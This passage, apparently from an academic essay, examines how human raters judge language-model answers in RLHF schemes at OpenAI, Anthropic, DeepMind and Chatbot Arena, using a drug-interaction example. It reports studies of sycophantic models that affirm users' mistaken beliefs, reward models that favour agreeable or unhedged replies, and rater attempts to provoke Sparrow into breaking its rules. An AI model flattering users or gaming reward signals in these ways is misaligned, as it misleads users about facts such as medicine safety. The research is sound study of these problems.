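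Suppose a rater has read the warning on the lisinopril label and knows that A is false. She still thinks A is more helpful in one respect, because it answers the question directly, while B doesn't make clear what counts as regular use. She might rank A first under the training priorities, but she has to rank B first under the evaluation priorities, even though her taste in answers and her opinion that A is false haven't changed.

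B should arguably win both times, because a false answer about medicines isn't helpful. The reversal is clearer if the user asks for a leaflet assuring patients that the two medicines do not interact, and one output is the leaflet while the other explains why the leaflet would be wrong. The leaflet wins during training because it follows the user's intention, and the explanation wins during evaluation. OpenAI's training raters also took part in the evaluations, so the same people had to apply both sets of priorities.

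The rater's employer can change which ranking is correct by changing the instructions, so these rankings cannot simply be reports of what she likes. She is like Brandom's bank employee, who has to wear a necktie. She judges the claim about the medicines to be unsupported in both cases, but only the evaluation ranking reflects that judgment.

The written criteria still left some room for the rater's own preferences. When the definitions did not settle a borderline case, the guiding principle in the instructions was to ask which output she would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task.

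### Whose judgment the rater gives

In OpenAI's scheme, a rater might be judging an answer for herself or working out what the researchers would say. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, raters provide independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, raters have some right to determine how the system should behave because they represent the wider population.

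The models give different results when a rater and a designer disagree. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that lisinopril and ibuprofen do not interact, and the rater knows from the label that they do. If her job is to extend his judgment, the correct choice is A, and he may overrule her if she chooses B. If her job is to provide evidence about the medicines, the correct choice is B, and her choice gives him some reason to change his mind. If she sits on a panel with authority over what the assistant may say, the panel's decision gives him a reason to change the assistant even if he remains unconvinced.

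She clearly attributes a fault to A only on the evidence model, where the evidence concerns the medicines themselves. On the extension model, she predicts what fault her employer would find, much as a passenger might predict that the guard will contradict the traveller about the platform without contradicting the traveller herself. On the authority model, she helps to decide something, which may be proper if the question is whether the assistant should discuss prescription medicines at all. But a panel's decision cannot make it true that ibuprofen leaves lisinopril's effect unchanged. Coyne assigns questions of factual accuracy, such as the correct dose of a medicine, to the evidence model.

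Extension and evidence can coincide. Coyne allows that designers may want raters to track an objective standard, in which case raters should follow the standard rather than the designers' opinions about particular answers. Anthropic's flight example seems to work this way. The researchers told raters to reject a claim that the assistant could not have had grounds for. A rater who applied the lesson to a new question would still have had to judge for herself what the assistant could know.

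Coyne classifies OpenAI's scheme as extension. He cites the screening for agreement and a passage in which Ouyang and colleagues say they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The passage supports him less than he suggests, because they list themselves between the raters and the customers whose prompts they used. The screening is better evidence, since a candidate who often disagreed with the researchers was unlikely to get the job, even if she was right.

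He classifies Anthropic's scheme as evidence because the researchers left the words open, selected raters for thoughtful conversation and hoped to benefit from "the wisdom of the crowd". For a question about lisinopril, though, the value of the crowd's judgement depends on how many raters know about the drug. Coyne argues that raters who supply evidence about facts should have expertise in the subject, and neither company selected its raters for medical knowledge. OpenAI generally told raters to skip cases they lacked the expertise to judge. That instruction helps only if raters recognise when they lack the expertise, and they may not recognise it with A because the answer is so short and plain.

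Coyne also argues that both schemes mix the models in ways that partly defeat their purpose. OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, but it also asked which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. That question would make more sense if OpenAI wanted evidence that its researchers lacked. Anthropic seemed to want raters' independent judgment, but its staff discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which made their judgment less independent. Coyne concedes that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

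His more serious objection is that raters told to check whether outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless will probably be unsure whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words or the community's standards. Different raters will choose differently, so the data will mix judgments made by different standards. He calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

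The charge is only partly convincing for OpenAI. Coyne quotes the general statement of the task but not the definitions, examples and rules for trade-offs that directly follow it. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their raters, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but each could have been clear about a different standard, and Coyne suspects that raters may be unable to put the problem into words. Raters have little room to apply different standards to "truthful", because the lisinopril label counts against A whether the rater is following company policy or her own conscience. They have more room with "harmless", because a cautious company and an independent-minded rater may disagree about how much risk a patient should be free to take. Under the guiding principle for borderline cases, the rater considers what she would rather receive,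 which invites the confusion Coyne describes just where she most needs to know whose standard to use.

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise Anthropic's "hands-off approach" to the criteria. They argue that leaving crowdworkers to interpret the words without a strong ethical framework shows a lack of commitment to settling what behaviour is acceptable, and may produce inconsistent verdicts. Given the examples of the flight and the animals, the criticism applies well to "harmful" but less well to "honest". They also list OpenAI's paper among those that report improvement without defining the principles, which is hard to reconcile with that paper's appendix.

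### Raters who must answer for their labels

A rater who chooses B as more truthful is making a kind of claim. She commits herself to B being more truthful, and she may or may not be entitled to that commitment. The company can ask her why, which it can't do with the model, and she can point to the drug label, say that she guessed, or take the verdict back.

The company can also penalise a rater. Anthropic banned a small number of workers who were providing very poor data, and OpenAI could turn away candidates whose rankings did not match its researchers' labels. Like exclusion from the festival in Brandom's example, these penalties change the person's standing, because her verdicts no longer count towards training the model. But the companies held raters answerable for different things. OpenAI's check made candidates answerable for their judgements, while Anthropic spot-checked how well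 people wrote and conversed, so a rater with lively conversations and poor verdicts could have stayed.

Being accountable to an employer differs from being accountable to the facts. If OpenAI's researchers had mislabelled a pair in the screening test, a well-informed candidate would have lost marks for labelling it correctly. If she understood her job as applying the researchers' judgments to new cases, she could have learned to submit labels she disagreed with without being dishonest. A user who later takes ibuprofen on the model's advice cannot challenge her.

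Coyne considers whether people who answer to designers can have any authority over them. He replies that organisations often create roles with independent powers, such as a government agency that supervises the government, and that a company could likewise set up the rating process and then keep its distance. He also warns against a company claiming to defer to its raters while keeping control of the result. Some responsibility for harmful outputs would then seem to have passed to the raters, although the company had kept most of it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote a similar point from an earlier Anthropic paper, that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define its alignment.

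### Voting without criteria or an employer

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, gave its raters no written criteria and did not employ them. Originally, visitors typed any question, read answers from two anonymous models, and voted for the better answer or called a tie. The operators used the votes mainly to rank the models.

A visitor taking lisinopril who voted for A because it was reassuring would not have broken any instruction. If she had looked up the interaction and voted for B instead, her vote would have counted the same. Unlike OpenAI's raters, who had to guess what a customer wanted, she knew why she was asking, and she might also have known that she had weak kidneys. Anthropic's raters also wrote their own questions, but they did so as paid work, so a rater who asked about lisinopril was probably not about to take ibuprofen.

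Coyne suggests that simply asking someone which output they prefer can be an invitation to exercise authority rather than a request for evidence. He does not think a lone rater has that authority, but a group may acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their choices. People who happen to visit a website are not such a sample, so their votes are better understood as evidence of what they like. That may be just what a developer wants to know about tone, but it is weak evidence about whether two medicines interact.

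### Applying the four tests

Both companies' schemes at least partly pass the test of standard. An Anthropic rater who rewarded the invented son was mistaken by the company's own examples, and an OpenAI rater who put helpfulness first during the evaluations was mistaken by the written priorities. A visitor to Chatbot Arena who voted for answer A because they liked it better made no such mistake. Anthropic's raters were in nearly the same position as that visitor when they chose the more helpful reply and honesty was not at issue. They could misread a reply or misapply the ordinary meaning of "helpful", but the company had given them little other guidance that they could get wrong.

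The test of grounds gives a worse result. Anthropic's guidance plainly calls for attention to grounds, yet raters tended to favor answers with dead links, which suggests that many responded to the appearance of a source. OpenAI had a related problem with caution. Its researchers told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning that an answer should admit what it cannot establish, and they suspect that raters came to reward hedging in general. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. A confident answer would have been well supported, since the pumpkin would very probably have exploded. A hedge reduces what a speaker is committed to, but it doesn't show that a stronger claim would have lacked support. A rater who chose B over A only because "usually" and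 "can" sounded careful would have made the same mistake, even though B was the right choice.

Early in the project, OpenAI's researchers asked raters about consequences directly, with a question about whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Answer A presents the same difficulty, because its worst consequence is for a patient with poor kidneys, and a rater who sees only the question cannot tell whether the user is one. She could still ask what A implies for such a patient, as she had to ask what the evasive reply about Hillary Clinton implied, but a narrow question about the output's manner would not prompt her to. An Anthropic rater could continue the conversation, so she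 could write that she was seventy-five and on a diuretic, and see whether the next reply contradicted the last.

Such a message is a challenge in Brandom's sense, and the next reply might contain a retraction. This is closer to answerability than a ranking is, though only the company received the rater's verdict. During the last phase of data collection, Anthropic also let its Upwork raters edit one of the two replies. A rater could change A's "do not interact" to a warning about regular use, and her edit would show exactly which claim she had rejected. Anthropic recorded the edited reply as better than the original and added the pair to the other comparisons, so her correction became one more preference in the training data. Edits affected less than a tenth of the data from that phase.

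## Asking raters whether a claim is supported or a rule is broken

Developers can also ask raters narrower questions than which answer is better. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, asked raters whether a quotation supports an answer and whether an answer breaks a particular rule. Answering these questions comes closer to judging commitment and entitlement than ranking answers overall does.

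### Whether a quotation supports an answer

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that answered questions using web search and supplied a word-for-word quote from a web page with each answer. Raters saw a question and two such answers. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply in conversation, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater needed more information or knew it was false. Raters then chose the answer they preferred.

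Raters marked plausibility and support separately, so an answer could have one without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a web page making the same claim. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, that is home to a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. The answer is correct, but the quoted sentence mentions neither Yorkshire nor the river, and raters marked the answer as plausible but unsupported. They were right, because a speaker can say something true without giving adequate grounds for it.

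Menick and colleagues recruited British residents with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. For the training data, they kept only people who agreed with the researchers' verdicts at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed. The researchers told raters not to look anything up and, for questions answered from Wikipedia, to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Raters also had to justify their choice of the better answer in at least seven words.

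The main results count an answer as a success only if raters ticked it as both plausible and supported. The best version succeeded on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Menick and colleagues put plausibility alone at around 90% for the short questions, so roughly half or more of the failures there were plausible answers that the quotation did not support.

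One set of comparisons comes very close to the test of grounds. The researchers took correct answers that people had already written for the short questions and changed only the evidence shown with them. When the evidence was a paragraph that a person had chosen, 83.5% of the answers earned both ticks. This fell to 51.3% with the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer, 19.1% with the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article, and 3.5% with a random sentence from the article. The answers stayed the same, so raters must have been responding to the evidence. Random sentences are easy to judge because they are obviously irrelevant. Closely matching sentences are harder, and raters rejected nearly half of the answers shown with them, though some of the answers they accepted may only have looked well supported.

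### Support compared with preference

For the short questions, raters' preferences mostly followed their judgments of support, partly because the instructions told them to prefer an answer with both ticks to one without. GopherCite's best version won 49.5% of comparisons against the human answers with their chosen paragraphs, with ties counted as half. Among the weaker sets of answers, an older question-answering system earned both ticks more often than the human answers with the closely matching sentences (58.3% against 51.3%), but raters preferred it less often (27.7% against 34.5%). Both differences are small enough to be chance.

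Raters' preferences followed support less closely when they were not asked to judge support. To compare GopherCite's explanations with popular Reddit answers, Menick and colleagues merged each claim and its quotation into one piece of text and dropped the question about support. One version of the model was given a few examples but no further training. Only 20.7% of its explanations had been rated both plausible and supported, but raters still preferred them in 30.4% of the comparisons with Reddit. For a trained version, the figures were 57.9% and 41.7%. The researchers report that raters in this comparison often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content.

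Suppose GopherCite had produced the two answers about lisinopril and ibuprofen, each with the passage on anti-inflammatory drugs from the American label. The passage contradicts A, so A is unsupported. A strict rater would have to mark B as unsupported too, because the passage must support the whole answer and it does not back B's opening claim about occasional doses. Since neither answer earns both ticks, the rater decides between them, and the instructions suggest helpfulness, fluent English and less to read as further criteria. A rater could therefore follow every instruction, judge the support correctly, and still choose A because it is shorter. A single tick for each whole answer cannot show that the evidence contradicts A, while B only goes a little beyond it.

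Raters also marked some false claims as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating false beliefs, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers earned both ticks. When raters compared the answers alone with trusted ones, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were not literally true. Under their instructions, a known falsehood did not count as supported, but they ticked the box anyway. Menick and colleagues think that the task encouraged this, because if no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a model that gives the true answer has nothing to quote. Brandom would let a speaker give the true answer without evidence until somebody challenged her.

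### One rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, kept the questions about support and added rules. They wrote 23 rules for their chatbot, Sparrow, including ones against making threats, offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings. In one task, raters read the start of a conversation and several possible continuations. They judged whether each continuation was plausible and whether its quotation supported it or, if it had no quotation, whether facts from the internet could support it. Then they picked the best continuation. In a separate task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it did.

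When a rater judges that Sparrow broke a rule, the rating attributes a fault and identifies which rule was broken. However, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that annotators usually don't record which guideline they used, so nobody can later trace a label back to a rule.

Glaese and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind of verdict. The preference model gave every response a score from which one could predict how often raters would choose it over another. The rule model read a conversation and a rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken it. In its best version, Sparrow drafted eight responses to each message and sent the one with the highest combined score:

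combined score = (predicted chance that raters prefer the response to an average one) × (geometric mean of the predicted chances that it follows each rule)

A single very likely breach lowers a response's score only slightly, because the geometric mean of 23 numbers is the 23rd root of their product. Suppose the rule model gives a response a 10% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following each of the other 22. The geometric mean is then about 0.90. If the preference model predicts that raters would choose this response over an average one 58% of the time, it scores about 0.52. That is higher than the 0.50 scored by an average response that is certain to break no rule. A single breach was also diluted during reinforcement learning, because the researchers averaged the rule scores before adding them to the preference score. They put the two on a common scale first, and included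 smaller terms for valid and concise replies.

Even so, the rule verdicts changed how Sparrow behaved. After training on preferences alone, raters liked Sparrow's responses much more, but it broke the rules more often. Training on both preferences and rule verdicts, with conversations designed to provoke breaches, reduced the violations and kept most of the gain in preference. Raters who tried to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and raters found 78% of its answers with quotations plausible and supported. The preferences and rule verdicts evidently contained different information. Glaese and colleagues suggest this is partly because many of the people who gave preferences had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it.

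Training did not make Sparrow harder to provoke into breaking five of the rules, including the one against medical advice. The researchers suspect that this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing search results to back its medical answers. Answer B, which quotes the label, might therefore be rated both largely supported and a breach of the rule. These verdicts are compatible because the rule limits what Sparrow may talk about, whatever evidence it has. A pharmacist could give B without breaking any such rule. So a verdict that an answer breaks a rule has deontic content, but it bears on the speaker's entitlement to a claim only if the rule is about evidence.

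Naming the rule also made raters more consistent. Pairs of raters independently judged 1,078 conversations against specific rules about harm and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether any specific rule had been broken and 0.37 on the general rule. Sparrow's way of dividing up the questions does not seem to be universal, since Coyne still recommended in 2026 that developers split rating into separate dimensions and collect each in the way that suits it.

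### From facts to violations

One way to determine whether a rule has been broken is to ask raters only for facts and let a program apply the rule. If a dress code bans short skirts and a rater reports that a skirt is short, the program records a violation. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's direct judgments of violation would agree with the program's.

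The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 2,000 photographs or short texts in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of them. In the other condition, workers read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict.

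People who judged violations directly found fewer of them than workers in the factual condition did. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It reached 63% among meals on which workers in the factual condition often disagreed.

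The researchers then trained classifiers on the two sets of labels and tested them on new items that people had judged directly. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues propose that judging facts and judging violations may be different tasks, and they ruled out some simpler explanations. Workers in a third condition learned the purpose of the factual questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but their answers still differed from the direct judgments. For meals and dogs, this information made no significant difference. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, did not change the results significantly either. The factual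 condition also gave each worker three chances to report a violation, while the direct condition gave only one. But considering three features one by one does not seem to be enough to produce the gap, because workers who knew the code gave similar verdicts whether they judged the features before or after the violation.

Leniency is harder to rule out. The researchers observe that workers gave close cases the benefit of the doubt, and suggest that this is because a factual mistake only misdescribes the world, while wrongly finding a violation may harm somebody. But the experiment did not vary the stakes, so it did not test this explanation directly. The gap was also largest for meals and dogs and smaller for comments, where the verdict most directly concerns something a person wrote. If fear of harming people fully explained the gap, one might expect the opposite, although the codes also differed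 in how vague their features were.

Brandom's account suggests that leniency and a difference in kind can be compatible. A worker who says that a skirt is short commits herself to little. If she says that it violates the dress code, she also commits herself to the wearer having done something wrong, and perhaps to a penalty. She may reasonably want better grounds before making this stronger claim. So she may apply the same idea of shortness to the same skirt and still answer the two questions differently, because her answers would commit her to different things.

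The difference would matter more for answer B than for answer A, which plainly conflicts with the label. A rater asked whether B contains any claim that the label doesn't support should say yes because of "usually tolerated". If she were asked whether B breaks a rule against unsupported medical claims, she might decide that one loose phrase in a sensible answer isn't enough to count as a violation. A developer who used the first question to count violations would penalise answers like B more often than people would. No one has shown that the gap would be the same size as in the experiment, which did not use chatbot answers, and raters may feel less need to be fair to a model.

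### Personal views and a single standard

Raters may answer with their personal opinions even when asked directly about a rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish instructions that invite annotators' own beliefs from instructions to apply one belief written into the guidelines. The first kind is useful for surveying opinion, while the second suits a company that wants a model to enforce its policy.

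Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third, so the group with the short definition agreed no better than the group giving personal opinions.

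Annotators therefore needed detailed criteria, not just a mention of them, to apply a common standard. This suggests that a rater told to choose the "more truthful" or "less harmful" answer may be applying only her own idea of the word. GopherCite's definition of support falls between these two kinds of instruction. It required the evidence to convince the rater herself, so thresholds could differ, but the researchers selected raters whose thresholds resembled their own.

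High agreement does not make the standard good, since careful raters would also agree if the guidelines contained a mistake about lisinopril. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let other people review and dispute the belief behind them. A pharmacist could find the mistake in the guidelines and ask the company to correct it, but nobody could find it in a list of clicks. Balagopalan and colleagues object that raters are still classifying posts under both kinds of instruction, because even with the detailed guidelines they judge whether a post fits a description, not whether its author has violated a policy.

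### From support to entitlement

A judgment of support is nearly a judgment of entitlement. The rater considers whether the reasons given are good enough for the claim, which can differ from whether she likes the claim and, as with Castleford, from whether it is true. The quotation also gives the claim a source, so a user can defer to the label when someone questions B. But this borrowed entitlement depends on the source, which a rater cannot question if she has to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

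The rater also sees only the evidence in favour. Suppose answer A came with a genuine quotation reporting that ibuprofen had no significant effect on blood pressure in the verapamil trial. Many raters would find it convincing, although the result does not carry over to lisinopril. A rater would have to know this already, because she is not allowed to look it up. The test of consequences gives a similar result. Raters had to check the whole answer, so they had some reason to notice contradictions, but they were not asked what A implies for a patient with weak kidneys.

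Menick and colleagues recognise the danger of selective quotation and suggest that a second system could search for passages that count against the claim. If that system presented the label's warning, it would be challenging A in Brandom's sense, and the rater could then judge whether A withstands the challenge. GopherCite had no such system, but the researchers could make it decline to answer by replacing low-scoring answers with "I don't know". When it attempted only 70% of the short questions, more than 90% of its answers earned both ticks. Declining to answer is safer than making a bad claim, but it doesn't help a user who has already received A and needs to be told that it was wrong.

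Glaese and colleagues give an example of the missing exchange from their own discussion of whether Sparrow's replies to a user were good. The user had asked for help finding a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague answered that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the first withdrew the objection. Another then noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", which did not make clear that it had no gender. The researchers think that people need this kind of discussion to judge subtle cases correctly. They were keeping score on one another as well as on Sparrow, because whoever made an objection had to defend it or take it back. Their paid raters worked alone and could mark an answer as supported without anyone asking them why.

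## Ratings of confident, agreeable and mistaken answers

When GopherCite's raters had evidence, their verdicts mostly followed it. A rater who gives one overall verdict often sees only the two answers, so unless she knows the subject, she has to guess how well supported they are from how they read. Answer A sounds certain, while B contains "usually" and "can". Several experiments since 2023 suggest that such wording affects ratings whether or not the claims have support. Raters may simply like confident answers, or they may be trying to judge support and getting it wrong.

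### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first examined how different errors affect the overall scores people give. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

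The researchers then told models to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. Since the instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without these instructions, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The comparison relies on the researchers' own verdicts, which they admit are not strictly unbiased.

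Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported that an answer contradicted itself. This may be partly because readers can find a contradiction on the page but have to look up a fact. There must be another reason too, because crowdworkers also wrongly thought that assertive answers repeated themselves less, and repetition is just as visible as contradiction. A general impression of quality seems to affect judgments about specific faults. For example, when Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, crowdworkers marked them as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

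Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). The researchers could not tell whether confidence made answers seem good or good answers sounded confident.

Raters do say they care about facts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. On average, participants rated the importance of being factual and informative at 88.7 out of 100. But their ratings of the responses were at least as closely associated with length, formatting and the language of refusal as with textual measures meant to represent the qualities they said they valued.

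On Brandom's account of preference, these people had committed themselves to choosing factual answers. There is only weak evidence that they broke that commitment, as the smoker who says he prefers health does, because a textual measure of factuality is a poor substitute for checking facts. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who prioritised a quality did favour models that others saw as strong in it. This suggests that raters were looking for the qualities they named but had to infer them from how the answers read.

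### The penalty for hedging

A hedge such as "may" or "I think" weakens a commitment, so the speaker needs less evidence to be entitled to it. Saying that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys requires evidence that it sometimes does, while saying that it will strain this user's kidneys requires evidence about the user. If a rater marks down "can" without considering which of these claims the evidence supports, she is responding to how much the speaker has claimed, not to whether it is justified. A hedge would have improved A. "I don't know of any interaction, but ask a pharmacist" is a poor answer, but it gives the user a reason to check.

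Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, checked whether annotators penalized hedging in four preference datasets used to train a public reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They preferred plain statements, such as A, but apparently didn't favor displays of certainty. The differences are small, and the counts don't show whether the hedges were justified. If models hedge more when they know less, annotators may have rejected some of the hedged texts because they were worse.

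The reward model allows a cleaner test of wording. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings made no claim that evidence could support, so the scores could only reflect the phrasing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar bias in other reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. However, a bias in a reward model is not enough to show that human raters share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' scores favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people's judgments did.

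*One Bias After Another* also proposes how an unbiased reward model should rank answers. A plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one. This ranking puts correct answers above wrong ones, but judging by entitlement would sometimes reverse the top two. If the traveller in the station had guessed platform 4 and been right, she would have been entitled to say "I think it's platform 4" but not to state it flatly.

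People use hedges well when they have something at stake. In a game by Zhou and colleagues, 25 players saw 50 difficult questions about capital cities, each with an answer from an AI agent. They won a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and could choose to look the answer up instead to avoid the risk. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time, although the researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as likely spammers. Other players, who saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds, averaged only 86% in later rounds, even though the agent's hedges were reliable again.

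*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar effect in a task people did with an AI partner. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the partner was wrong, acceptance of its mistakes fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of its correct turns did not change significantly.

In both experiments, people treated a hedge as a reason not to rely on an answer. An assertion entitles its hearer to act on it, and a hedge limits that entitlement. A rater who will not take the ibuprofen has less use for the limit, and may only find the sentence less satisfying. *compar:IA* (2026), by the operators of a French government website where visitors compare models, warns that visitors may favour confident answers over cautious ones of similar quality, and that this effect is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

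### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. If the user had written, "I've read that ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril," answer A would confirm that belief and answer B would correct it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

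In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with a mistaken user against replies that corrected the user. To make the agreeable replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above bare corrections 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement than it seems, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while the agreeable replies gave many, though bad ones. When a correction explained the user's mistake, the model usually scored it above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

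Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to somebody else's misconception, so the pleasure of being told they were right doesn't explain their mistakes. They may have found the false reply convincing, or just better written.

A much broader comparison limits the claim that raters reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 41,783 exchanges from three datasets on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades matched human labels on about 92% of test items. For each dataset, the table shows the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less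 agreeable one, in percentage points. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Anthropic's raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right, as they would if they were judging the claim. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who voted on replies to their own messages, favoured it most when the user was wrong. The last two columns also differ in subject, so the validity of the user's claim may not explain the whole contrast, but a similar contrast appears with stakes. As stakes rose from low to high, the margin in favour of agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data and rose from 7.8 to 16.3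 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the task raters are given in each scheme.

They also point out that training on a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to agree in general. This is Brandom's gerrymandering problem again, because a record of correct verdicts may also fit the rule "agree with the user".

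In 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. According to its preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a less agreeable one. They also rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

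In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a blog essay from about mid-2026, Tappin accepts that the study measures the difference between the two chatbots well but disputes what that difference implies about harm. The *Science* article reports that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers on the internet and advice columnists, and friends might have affirmed the actions as often as the chatbots did. And in one experiment, the researchers had told the less agreeable chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

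A chatbot that has decided against the user before hearing the story is no more entitled to its verdict than one that always takes the user's side. Participants who gave lower marks to the chatbot that prejudged the user may have been rightly objecting to an unfair judgment. Those who gave sycophantic chatbots higher marks were probably not just enjoying the flattery either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier work in which participants also rated sycophantic models as less biased. People can enjoy flattery without thinking it is impartial, so these participants had made a mistaken judgment about the models.

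### False approvals after training

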